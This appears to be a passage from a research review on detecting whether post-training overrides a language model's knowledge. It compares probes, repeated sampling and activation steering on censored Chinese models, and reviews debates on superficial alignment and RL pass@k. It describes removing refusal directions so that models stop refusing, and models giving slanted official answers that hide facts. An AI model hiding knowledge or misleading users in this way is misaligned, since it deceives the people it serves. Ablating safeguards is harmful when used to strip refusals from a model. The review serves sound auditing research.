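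Labels are the main difficulty in using this kind of probing to find overrides. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that it can only identify concepts that researchers were already looking for and could define well enough to label. Researchers would normally train the probe on labelled settled facts and then apply it to disputed political claims. But Herrmann and Levinstein's warning applies here, because the probe might have learned to recognise what most Westerners believe.

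### Searching for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method that doesn't need true/false labels for its training statements. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The researchers take a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They run the model on both versions and save an activation for each. The most obvious difference between the versions is the final word. To remove that difference from the activations, they subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No".

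They then fit a probe with the same formula as before. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that it gives to the "Yes" and "No" versions, training minimises the average over all questions of

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 50% for everything, so the second term rewards confidence. Two outputs of 50% give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. To answer a question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 in the second case. The answer is yes if the average is above 0.5.

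The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". A probe that confidently classifies every true answer as false would also have a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues chose whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy. This requires labels, although they describe a way to avoid that in principle.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after a correction for bias towards one option, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. A more relevant test for overrides used prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. These prompts lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, UnifiedQA's answers changed because of a misleading prompt rather than training, and the prompts didn't mislead most of the other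 models.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of a question can satisfy this loss, not just truth. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question with an even number of letters, and the reverse for every other question. Both terms of the loss would then be zero. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe or that a linear formula could express it, but it means a low loss is no evidence that a probe has found truth.

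The methods tended to find whichever property was most prominent. Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The methods' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, while many of the CCS probes perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of Alice, an expert whom everybody copies. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion of the film instead of the reviewer's.

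Principal component analysis, a standard technique, made much the same mistakes as CCS. It finds the direction in which the activations vary most and has no consistency rule, which suggests that the rule in CCS contributes little to its results.

The Chinese government could have the same role as Alice on a question about Taiwan. A model that has read years of official statements probably represents the government's stated position. An unsupervised probe might recover that position, even if the rest of the model's knowledge supports a different answer.

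One attempted repair, from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), groups similar activations and normalises each group separately to remove prominent features other than knowledge. But Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found that the basic problem remains. They tested CCS and several other methods on Llama 3.1 models without post-training. On one dataset of public statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when the prompt was about accuracy.

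Canavan and colleagues also tested training sets in which nearly every example was correct, as would be the case for an auditor looking for rare overrides. This imbalance made the methods less accurate too. Combining several probes, or adding labels from an easier task, only partly helped.

Another approach is to check whether a probe responds sensibly to negation. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, wrote pairs of opposing harmful and safe statements, added "Yes" or "No" to each, and applied CCS to 16 models. Their contradiction index is

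p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No)

A probe that gives the two "Yes" versions 0.85 and 0.88, and the two "No" versions 0.15 and 0.12, scores 0.77. This means it accepts both statements, which is an internal counterpart to self-contradiction. In a control, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". The scores got worse for models that had separated the statements well, so their probes were responding to the negation and not just to the sentence's form.

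However, a probe could pass this test without tracking truth. A developer that approves of a statement will usually disapprove of its opposite, so a probe that tracks the developer's approval would also reverse under negation.

### Recognising a subject is not the same as knowing the facts

Probes can easily detect political subjects in censored models. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) matched 24 prompts on subjects such as Tibet and Tiananmen with 24 neutral prompts and trained probes to tell the two groups apart. The probes scored 100% on all nine models, at every layer tested. But they also scored 100% at separating food from technology, and even when Frank shuffled the labels at random.

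The shuffled result is expected, because each activation in Qwen3-8B contains 4,096 numbers and Frank had only 48 prompts. With so many more weights than examples, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling, so its accuracy on the training examples is not evidence that it found a real signal.

Frank therefore trained probes on five of the six political subjects and tested them on the remaining one. Accuracy ranged from 93.8% to 100% across eight models. With shuffled labels, it was about 50% in cross-validation. These results are much better evidence that the models represent political sensitivity in general, but they probably overstate how well, because Frank chose the best layer to report after seeing the results. For GLM-4, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, accuracy was 94.8% at the best layer but averaged 78.8% across the middle and later layers. The tests on Hong Kong and COVID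 also used only two prompts each.

Even a perfect probe result would show only that a model recognises a sensitive subject, not that it knows the facts or has learned to hide them. Probes detected sensitive subjects well in both Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4, but human raters found propaganda in 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's Chinese answers and judged 88% of GLM-4's accurate. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), a companion paper, concludes that detection doesn't determine the answer. A linear probe can detect sensitivity in all the models, but this does not mean that they all represent it in the same direction.

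To find out whether this representation affects the answers, Frank changed it while the models were writing. The direction v is the difference between the average activations for political and neutral prompts, scaled to length 1. The new activation is

h′ = h − α(h · v)v

An α of 1 would remove the direction exactly. The values Frank used on Qwen3-8B, from 2 to 20, reverse the activation's component along v. At α = 8, the setting at which refusals disappeared, the reversed component is seven times its original size.

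Frank reports that three of the four models then answered factually, but the human ratings support this less than the summary suggests. Of 32 responses from these models, the number rated accurate rose from 15 (46.9%) to 17 (53.1%). The three models had originally refused only 4% to 10% of political prompts, so there was little censorship to remove. A direction based on a wider range of subjects had a much weaker effect, cutting refusals on one set of prompts from 23.6% to about 18.4%.

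Qwen3-8B, the fourth model, confabulated in 72% of its responses, for example by describing Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Only 1% of its responses were accurate. The 72% seems to include vague answers that strayed from the subject, since Frank's breakdown has 39% naming the wrong event, 20% giving the wrong date and 14% filler.

Frank's explanation is that the direction in Qwen3-8B carries both knowledge of the event and the signal to censor it. The changes may also have been large enough to damage the model, as 19% of the responses were garbled. But the same model gave no wrong events when a different direction, associated with refusing harmful requests, was changed, so the size of the changes alone doesn't explain the result. Either way, a model that can't give the true answer after such a change may still have known it beforehand.

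### Fewer refusals and more official answers

Frank also compared successive Qwen models on 16 political prompts in Chinese. Qwen2.5-7B refused one, Qwen3-8B refused four, and two Qwen3.5 models refused none. Over the same period, the average score for pro-government slant rose from 4.33 to 4.83 and then to the maximum of 5. Judged by refusals alone, the newest models would seem the least censored.

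The slant scores are less certain than the refusals because another model, Gemini, assigned them. In a different set of 96 responses, Gemini labeled 43 politically evasive, and a human rater agreed on only 14. If the trend is real, repeated sampling will be less useful, because a model that always gives the official account contradicts itself less often than one that sometimes refuses.

In another test, Frank measured how much more often models censored questions about China than parallel questions about Western countries, and the results depended heavily on the number of prompts. With eight prompts per group, the gap for Kimi K2 was 88 percentage points, but with 32 it was only 9. DeepSeek V3-0324 went from 75 points to −3, while Baidu's ERNIE moved in the opposite direction, from −50 to 74. With eight prompts, a single changed answer moves the result by 12.5 points. Sampling each prompt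 a hundred times wouldn't solve this problem, because the eight prompts might still be unrepresentative.

### Thirty answers to each question

Orgad and colleagues applied both sampling and probing to the same trivia questions, which makes the two methods easier to compare. They sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1 and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. They then trained probes to recognise each pattern from the activation of a single answer, which the model generated by always choosing the most likely token. The table shows the AUROC for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B.

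| Pattern in 30 answers | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses at least half the time | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Correct at least half the time | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Right and wrong answers about equally common | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| More than ten different answers | 0.90 | 0.84 |

The probes were worst at detecting the two patterns most like an override: a repeated wrong answer, and an even split between right and wrong answers. They were far better at detecting many scattered answers. All of the patterns also occurred in the base model, so two competing answers are not enough to show that post-training caused the conflict.

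Orgad and colleagues then used a different probe, trained to recognise correct answers, to choose one answer from each set of 30. This raised the instruction-tuned model's accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions. The largest gains came on questions where the model usually gave a wrong answer, split its answers between right and wrong, or gave many different answers. Part of the gain comes from how the researchers chose the groups. If a model gives the same wrong answer most of the time, choosing its most common answer will always fail, which leaves another method plenty of room to improve. Still, the probe often picked out the right answer when wrong ones were more frequent.

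The results were less encouraging on new tasks. A probe trained on one dataset usually scored above chance on others, but rarely did better than reading the model's output probabilities. The exceptions were tasks that needed similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. The scoring was also generous, because it counted a probe that consistently mistook wrong answers for right ones as a success. A probe trained on trivia may therefore add little on political questions.

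### Answers that never appeared in a thousand samples

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave the idea of hidden knowledge a precise definition. They consider every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer to a question, and measure

K = number of pairs in which the right answer scores higher / number of pairs

External scores use only the model's output probabilities. One is the probability that the model generates the answer, and another is P(True), the probability that it outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Internal scores come from a probe that reads the model's internal computation. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score produces a clearly higher average K than every external one.

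One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW also makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The model's answer probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, P(True) did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

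Gekhman and colleagues repeated this with three instruction-tuned models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. On average, the probe scored 40% higher in relative terms than the best external score (for example, 0.70 compared with 0.50). The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

The researchers also drew 1,000 answers to each question from the model. On 56% of the questions, every answer was wrong. The researchers then added the right answer to the list, and on 9% of all questions the probe ranked it above every wrong answer, although the model had never produced it. The figure falls to 7.2% if the model must also have given the right answer a probability below 1%.

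This is more surprising the more wrong answers each list contained. With only five wrong answers per list, a random ranking would have put the right answer first one time in six, which is also about 9% of all questions. But most lists were probably much longer, since Orgad and colleagues often found more than ten different answers in only 30 samples. The main result is also less open to this objection, because K compares all the pairs and not just the top answer.

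Given these failures, a thousand wrong answers don't show that a model lacks the right one. They also don't show that fine-tuning overrode it, because developers had no obvious reason to hide who makes a bus. To attribute a similar gap on political questions to fine-tuning, a tester would need to show that it is larger than the gap on ordinary questions.

### Common misconceptions

Misconceptions that a model repeats consistently are hard to detect by sampling. Cho and colleagues compared how well several methods distinguish the correct and incorrect answers that TruthfulQA supplies for each question. The table gives each method's AUROC.

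| Model | Semantic entropy | P(True) | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The probe did best on every model, and semantic entropy was only slightly better than chance. But the test suits the probe, which scores each answer separately. Semantic entropy normally gives one score per question, so it would score a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question equally. The models also processed answers they had not written, and Cho and colleagues leave open how well the probes would work on a model's own text.

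The advantage largely disappeared on ordinary questions. On three other datasets, P(True) for Qwen2-7B scored 0.93 to 0.95, and a simple internal measure scored 0.91 to 0.97. A tester who can see token probabilities may therefore not need a probe for facts about which the model has no strong misconception.

Political questions may be more like TruthfulQA, but a probe trained on TruthfulQA might not work on them. When Cho and colleagues tested their TruthfulQA probes on the three other datasets, each model's average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66. Training on several datasets together raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. Combining datasets hardly helped the GPT-2 models, but these are smaller and not instruction-tuned, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference mattered.

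On another dataset, HaluEval, the TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47. A score well below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rate false answers as truer than correct ones. Probes trained directly on HaluEval reached 0.99, so the model did encode which answers were correct, but in a different direction from the one the TruthfulQA probes had learned. An auditor who used only the TruthfulQA probes could mistake their low scores for evidence that the model believes the falsehoods.

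### The same gap in base models

A gap between a model's answers and what a probe reads from its activations can't prove that fine-tuning has overridden pretrained knowledge, because base models show such gaps too. GPT-J answered 56.0% of Burns and colleagues' questions correctly after the correction for bias, while a supervised probe on its activations reached 78.1%. On TruthfulQA, probes on GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium beat semantic entropy by 0.24 in AUROC.

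The gap has several possible causes. A base model's training text contains many common mistakes, so the most likely continuation may be false even if the model also represents the correct answer. Base models can also be bad at interpreting questions. And a supervised probe may learn part of the task from its labels. CCS, trained without labels, reached only 61.7% on GPT-J, much closer to the model's own score.

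Gekhman and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so their results don't show whether post-training widened the gap. Comparing the base and post-trained versions of one model, on both sensitive and neutral questions, would answer this. Suppose the results looked like this:

| Questions and model | True answer in samples | True answer preferred by probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, base | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
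| Neutral, post-trained | 75% | 84% | 9 points |
| Sensitive, base | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| Sensitive, post-trained | 20% | 78% | 58 points |

Post-training widened the gap by 48 points on sensitive questions and narrowed it by one point on neutral ones. This would be good evidence that post-training had changed the model's answers while leaving the true answer readable inside it. Researchers would need to fit a new probe to each version on the same training questions, because post-training can move the direction a probe relies on.

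If the probe's result on the sensitive questions had also fallen to 20%, there would be no gap between the probe and the samples, but the samples' fall from 70% to 20% would still show an override. Comparing the samples with the base model's detects the override, and the probe helps to show whether the original answer is still there. Requiring a gap before calling something an override would exclude most of the plausible claims that Slocum and colleagues planted, because the probes agreed with the false answers.

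### Choosing and combining methods

The methods differ most in the access they need and in the mistakes they tend to make.

| Method | Access | Labels | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling one prompt | Chat | None to find variation, but an answer key to say which answer is true | Many answers per question | Misses consistent falsehoods |
| Sampling many wordings | Chat | The same | Writing fair paraphrases | Confuses ordinary prompt sensitivity with an override |
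| P(True) | Token probabilities | None | One short query per answer | Repeats confident mistakes |
| Supervised probe | Weights | Dozens to thousands of true and false statements | One pass per statement | Fails on new subjects |
| CCS | Weights | None for training, but some way to tell which end means "true" | Two passes per question | Finds a more prominent feature |
| Changing a direction | Weights | Two contrasting sets of prompts | New answers at each strength, and people to rate them | Damages knowledge as well as behaviour |

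Sampling can take more computation than probing once the labels exist. Gekhman and colleagues drew about 1.7 million answers per model and used another language model to check them. A probe needs only one pass through the model for each statement. For politically sensitive facts, labelling may be a bigger obstacle than computation, because somebody has to establish what happened. Researchers can use the Jacobian lens without labelled statements by looking for words such as "false" in its output, but the results can reflect which words training made more or less likely.

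Outsiders studying closed models such as GPT-5.4 can only use methods that don't need the weights, such as repeated sampling. For open models, it makes sense to start by sampling answers to differently worded prompts, then use probes where the samples leave a specific doubt. Sampling can also produce answers for a probe to score, such as two different death tolls for the same shooting.

A probe is even more useful when every sample agrees, but the tester has to supply the alternatives. If the model in the earlier shooting example always gives the government's figure of 12 deaths instead of the historians' 300, the tester could write the same sentence with 12, 50, 300 and 700 deaths, and score each version with a probe trained on well-documented shootings in other countries. They would do the same for an invented shooting, in case the probe gives certain numbers higher scores whatever the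 event. If 300 scored clearly highest for the real shooting but not for the invented one, that would suggest that the model has kept the historians' figure. It could also mean that the probe has learned to recognise what historians say, whether or not the model treats it as true.

Requiring two methods to agree reduces false alarms but misses more overrides. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the inconsistency test caught 40 of the 50 overrides and raised 190 false alarms. If a probe has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the test's, the two methods will jointly flag about 70 questions, including 32 of the overrides. The share of flags that are correct rises from 17% to 46%.

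The two methods' mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, since an obscure or ambiguous question can cause errors in both. The probe may also be less accurate than this example assumes. The probe on Qwen3-32B, for instance, flagged 43% of truthful answers. The rule would also discard every override that produces consistent answers, where sampling finds nothing and a probe is most useful. A tester can look for these overrides by running the probe on consistent answers too and using the base model to check the flagged ones.

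## How deeply fine-tuning changes a model

When a probe finds the true answer inside a model that never gives it, whether fine-tuning made only a shallow change depends on what "shallow" means. The word is used in at least four ways. A change may be shallow because the model's stored knowledge stays as it was, because only a few tokens in each answer change, because a new prompt or a little more training reverses it, or because it doesn't extend beyond questions like those in the training data.

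A change can be shallow in one of these senses and deep in another. Suppose post-training makes a model say that 12 people died in the shooting from the earlier example, when the base model says 300. Only one number in the answer has changed, but the model might also use the new number when it writes a school lesson or ranks the decade's worst shootings, and it might stick to it through a long argument. Belief depth, the measure Slocum and colleagues used for planted claims, doesn't depend on how many tokens change.

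### Facts and truth inside the model

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked inside base and post-trained versions of the same models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. To find where the models stored facts, they used a method called causal tracing. The model read a statement and had to label it true or false. The researchers saved its internal states as it read a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and then ran it on a false one, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". During the run on the false statement, they replaced a single state, at one layer and one token, with the corresponding state from the true one. They then recorded

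ln[P(TRUE) / P(FALSE)]

and repeated the test for every layer and token. High values mark the positions that carry the relevant knowledge.

The base and post-trained models relied on nearly the same positions, mainly the tokens for the city, the country and the end of the prompt. Across the Llama comparisons, the two models' maps had correlations of 0.98 to 0.998. However, the researchers had set the lower half of each map's range to zero, which hides differences among the weaker positions. Individual positions also still differed by up to half the scale.

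Two models can store a fact in the same place but represent it differently. To test for this, Du and colleagues moved internal states between a base model and its post-trained version. The base model's states nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but the reverse transfer often failed. Post-training had apparently left the old representations usable and added new ones that didn't work in the base model.

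They also compared truth directions, which they found by subtracting a model's average activation for false statements from its average for true ones. A probe built this way from Llama's base model classified statements in the instruction-tuned version with 81% to 99% accuracy, depending on the subject. Its accuracy was always within four percentage points of that of a probe built from the instruction-tuned model. Adding the base model's direction to the instruction-tuned model's activations switched that model's answers between "true" and "false" about as well as adding the instruction-tuned model's own direction.

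This is useful to an auditor, who could fit a probe on a base model and expect it to work on the post-trained version. But it is weak evidence about overrides, because the statements were about topics such as cities, translations and chemical symbols, where developers had no reason to change what the model had learned. Another set contained facts from the fine-tuning data, but the researchers did not select them for contradicting the base model. A truth direction could stay the same while training moved a particular claim from the false side to the true side. That is roughly what happened to the plausible claims that Slocum and colleagues planted. Researchers could check for this by taking statements that censored Qwen models get wrong and applying a base model's probe to them in both the base and post-trained versions.

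### Refusals in base models

The same comparison gave a different result for refusals. Llama's base model refused 21% of harmful requests, and its instruction-tuned version refused 98%. If every request had the same chance of being refused, this would be a shift of 5.2 in log-odds, enough to lower an answer's probability from 95% to 9%. The two models' refusal directions had little in common. When Du and colleagues removed the instruction-tuned model's own direction from its activations, refusals fell from 98% to 1%. Removing the base model's direction instead lowered them only to 95%.

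They conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction, but results from an intermediate version of Llama that had only supervised fine-tuning complicate this. Adding the base model's direction made that version refuse 85% of harmless requests, so the direction did transfer in this test. Removing the base model's direction did not change its refusal rate on harmful requests, but removing its own direction only lowered that rate from 99% to 79%, so the removal test was weak for that model.

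Even 21% is surprising for a model that has only learned to continue text. Earlier experiments, which Du and colleagues build on, tested three base models and their chat versions on 100 harmful requests. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and the chat versions refused 90%. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, removing a single direction almost eliminated the base model's refusals, which suggests that fine-tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism. Removing a direction did not have this effect in LLaMA 1 7B, although that base model also refused about half the requests.

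Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 may have partly copied their refusals from ChatGPT, since their training text was collected after its release and may have contained some of its refusals. LLaMA 1 was trained on older text. Its refusals were short and blunt, often some version of "I don't understand" or "I don't know how to help", which people commonly write online. The prompt also has a large effect. Pythia 12B, another base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt had only "User" and "Assistant" labels, and all of them when it described a polite, helpful assistant. This is what we would expect if a base model imitates whichever character the prompt describes.

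A censored model's refusal does not prove that post-training caused it, because the base model may refuse the same question when a prompt presents the base model as an assistant. A tester therefore has to give both models the same prompt.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The view that post-training mostly teaches a format became prominent in 2023, when the LIMA researchers turned a base model into a good assistant by fine-tuning it on only 1,000 examples. In the same year, Lin and colleagues gave base models the answers of their post-trained versions, up to each point, and checked whether both models would choose the same next token. The models usually agreed, and the differences were mostly stylistic, such as opening phrases and safety disclaimers. They also got assistant-like answers from base models with a carefully written prompt, without fine-tuning.

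Agreement on most tokens is weaker evidence than it looks. The base model predicts each token from the text the trained model has already written, so if the trained model starts with "No" where the base model would have started with "Yes", the base model will probably still agree with much of the explanation that follows. Small differences also add up. A base model that gives each token of a 100-token answer a 95% probability has only a 0.6% chance of producing the whole answer by itself. Counting tokens would also make a serious override look like a tiny change if it altered only one number, such as a death toll.

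Lake and colleagues extended the prompting experiment. They had GPT-4 rate the helpfulness of Llama 2's answers to disputed questions on a scale up to 5. The plain base model scored 2.21, the base model with worked examples in its prompt scored 4.00, and the chat model scored 4.78. When the researchers also added hints about what an answer should contain, the base model's answers resembled the chat model's about as closely as the chat model's answers resembled each other. They consider this further support for the hypothesis, but the hints supplied part of the content. The experiment therefore shows only that the base model can write such answers when steered towards them. It doesn't show whether the base model would have chosen the same content without the hints.

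Part of the trouble is that nobody had defined "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, suggest measuring it by the length of the shortest program that makes a model good enough at a task,

C(T_δ | θ) = min {length of P : score of P on T, given θ, ≥ δ}

where T is the task, δ the required score, θ the model's weights and P a program that can use them. The program may contain a prompt, some training examples or small changes to the weights, all compressed. If a short program is enough, most of what the task requires was already in the model.

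Some of the programs were very short. One of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the accuracy of Olmo3-32B on a set of school mathematics problems to 72.2%, whereas no base model in the study solved more than 29.6% unaided. The program lengths are upper limits, since shorter programs might exist. Critics had objected that retraining only a model's output layer isn't enough for mathematics, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that retraining only that layer is just an inefficient way to adapt a model.

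Other results fit the hypothesis less well. The researchers got at most 58.4% accuracy from the base version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, and this took a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of the model's own weights at 16 bits each, so the program could have contained an entire replacement model. After post-training, the best accuracy was 82.8%. Some of the improvement may be due to training data for this test that was included in post-training, but post-training evidently did more than teach a format.

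Program length also doesn't measure how much of a model's behaviour a program affects. The instruction "Always give the government's figures." takes fewer than 300 bits and could change thousands of answers. An override can therefore be shallow, in the sense that it adds little information, and still affect answers on every subject the government has an opinion on.

### Do models return to their pretrained behaviour?

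Another argument for shallowness is that fine-tuning is easy to undo. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji and colleagues explain this through data compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because a token with probability p needs only −log₂ p bits. A model of limited size saves the most bits by fitting its largest dataset, which is the pretraining text. They argue that further training will therefore erase what the model learned from the small alignment dataset much faster than what it learned in pretraining, so the model will drift back towards its pretrained behaviour.

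A simplified version shows where the argument gets its strength. Let N₁ and N₂ be the numbers of tokens in the pretraining and fine-tuning data, and L₁ and L₂ the model's average loss on each. Suppose training has found the parameters that minimise the total, N₁L₁ + N₂L₂. At a minimum, a very small change in the parameters leaves the total unchanged, so

N₁ dL₁ + N₂ dL₂ = 0, which gives dL₂ = −(N₁ / N₂) dL₁

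Pretraining on 10 trillion tokens uses 10,000 times as much data as fine-tuning on 1 billion. A change that improved the loss on pretraining text by 0.00001 would worsen the loss on the fine-tuning data by 0.1.

But developers usually train on one dataset and then the other, rather than minimising that total. If fine-tuning has run until L₂ is at a minimum, a small change in the parameters leaves L₂ almost the same, whatever it does to L₁, and the large ratio disappears. How fragile the fine-tuned behaviour is then depends on how sharply L₂ rises around the minimum, which the dataset sizes don't determine. Reinforcement learning fits the assumption even less well, because the model learns from its own samples and there is no fixed dataset to count.

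The equation also doesn't determine whether new training will improve or degrade the fine-tuned behaviour, so a model returns to its pretrained behaviour only if the new training pushes it in that direction. In Casademunt and colleagues' experiments, for example, training on ordinary chat data made the censored Qwen models more truthful, but training on the same questions with DeepSeek's answers made them less truthful.

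What a model learns earlier may also persist more. Survey experiments by Liu, Xu and colleagues fit this idea, since older preferences were harder to change. Reisizadeh and colleagues reported that a model quickly recovered forgotten news text, but this is weaker evidence because they fine-tuned the model on some of that text and it may have been relearning it.

A better test would train the model further on text unrelated to the override. Researchers could take a model fine-tuned to give a death toll as 12 instead of the base model's 300, train it on cookery articles, and ask for the toll at intervals. If its answers moved towards 300, it would be returning to the base model's answer, whereas if they scattered across many numbers, the extra training would only have damaged the override. A copy that learned 12 in pretraining would show how much drift to expect when there is no earlier answer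 to return to.

### The debate over pass@k

The most detailed evidence on whether post-training adds anything new comes from mathematics and programming, where a program can check each answer and reinforcement learning can reward the correct ones. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this training lets a model solve problems that its base model can't. It uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, averaged over all problems. The formula is the same as for leak@k, 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), but c is now the number of correct solutions among the n samples.

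Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. For example, a base model might solve each of ten problems in 10% of attempts. After training, it might solve six of them in 90% of attempts and never solve the other four. Pass@1 would rise from 10% to 54%, but the base model would do better with nine or more attempts per problem. With 64 attempts, the base model would solve almost all ten problems, while the trained model would still solve only six.

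The table shows Yue and colleagues' results from training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Omni-MATH and MATH500 are sets of math problems, and all figures are percentages.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
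| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Training greatly improves results with one attempt, but the gains are gone with 256 attempts. The base model comes out ahead only in some cases. After 150 training steps, the base and trained models were about level, and three of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared ended slightly above the base model on Omni-MATH. The base model led after longer training and in some other tests. It solved 23 of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition, while a trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

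Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't add new ones. They also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, and found that these solutions resembled the answers the base model tended to give. They checked this on only two problems.

The trained model's answers were less varied, which might by itself explain why extra attempts helped it less. So the researchers raised its temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's. The trained model improved slightly but still fell behind the base model. Du and colleagues similarly found that certain neurons, which make a model more or less confident without changing which token ranks first, much as temperature does, were largely the same before and after post-training. In both studies, post-training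 doesn't look like a simple drop in temperature that a tester could reverse by raising it.

Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger model, gave a different result. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. Post-training can therefore add abilities when its data contain something the model didn't already have, just as thousands of synthetic documents can add a belief.

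### Lucky guesses and longer training

Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the right one. A high pass@k might therefore reflect luck. To check, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that the models rarely got right. The base model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and for five of the six from AIME that they could judge.

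Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the written reasoning were correct. When only the answer had to be correct, Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its trained version, as in the earlier study. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025, even with 1,024 attempts. The difference was less clear on two easier sets of problems, and training brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes a lot of physics.

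An 8-billion-parameter model checked the reasoning in each solution several times, and some of its verdicts were checked by hand. Its mistakes could distort the comparison in either direction. If it accepted 1% of flawed solutions, a problem with 100 attempts that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning would have a 63% chance of passing. It might also reject sound solutions that skip steps, which could count against a base model that has never learned to show its work.

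Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding right answers can improve reasoning. Suppose a model reasons correctly 20% of the time, and gets the right answer 90% of the time when its reasoning is correct and 10% of the time when it is flawed. Then 69% of its right answers come from correct reasoning, so rewarding right answers favours correct reasoning too. This argument requires the model to already reason correctly some of the time. It explains how correct reasoning becomes more common, which is compatible with the view that all of it came from the base model.

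Other researchers replied that the training had been too short. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, argue that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes gains from long training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, including 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The recipe included a KL penalty, but the researchers periodically replaced the reference model with the current one. After each replacement, the penalty limits only how far the model moves from the new reference. These shifts in log-odds add up, so the penalty no longer keeps the final model close to the original. But the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1, so its gains don't show what reinforcement learning could add to a pure base model.

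### Results from 2026

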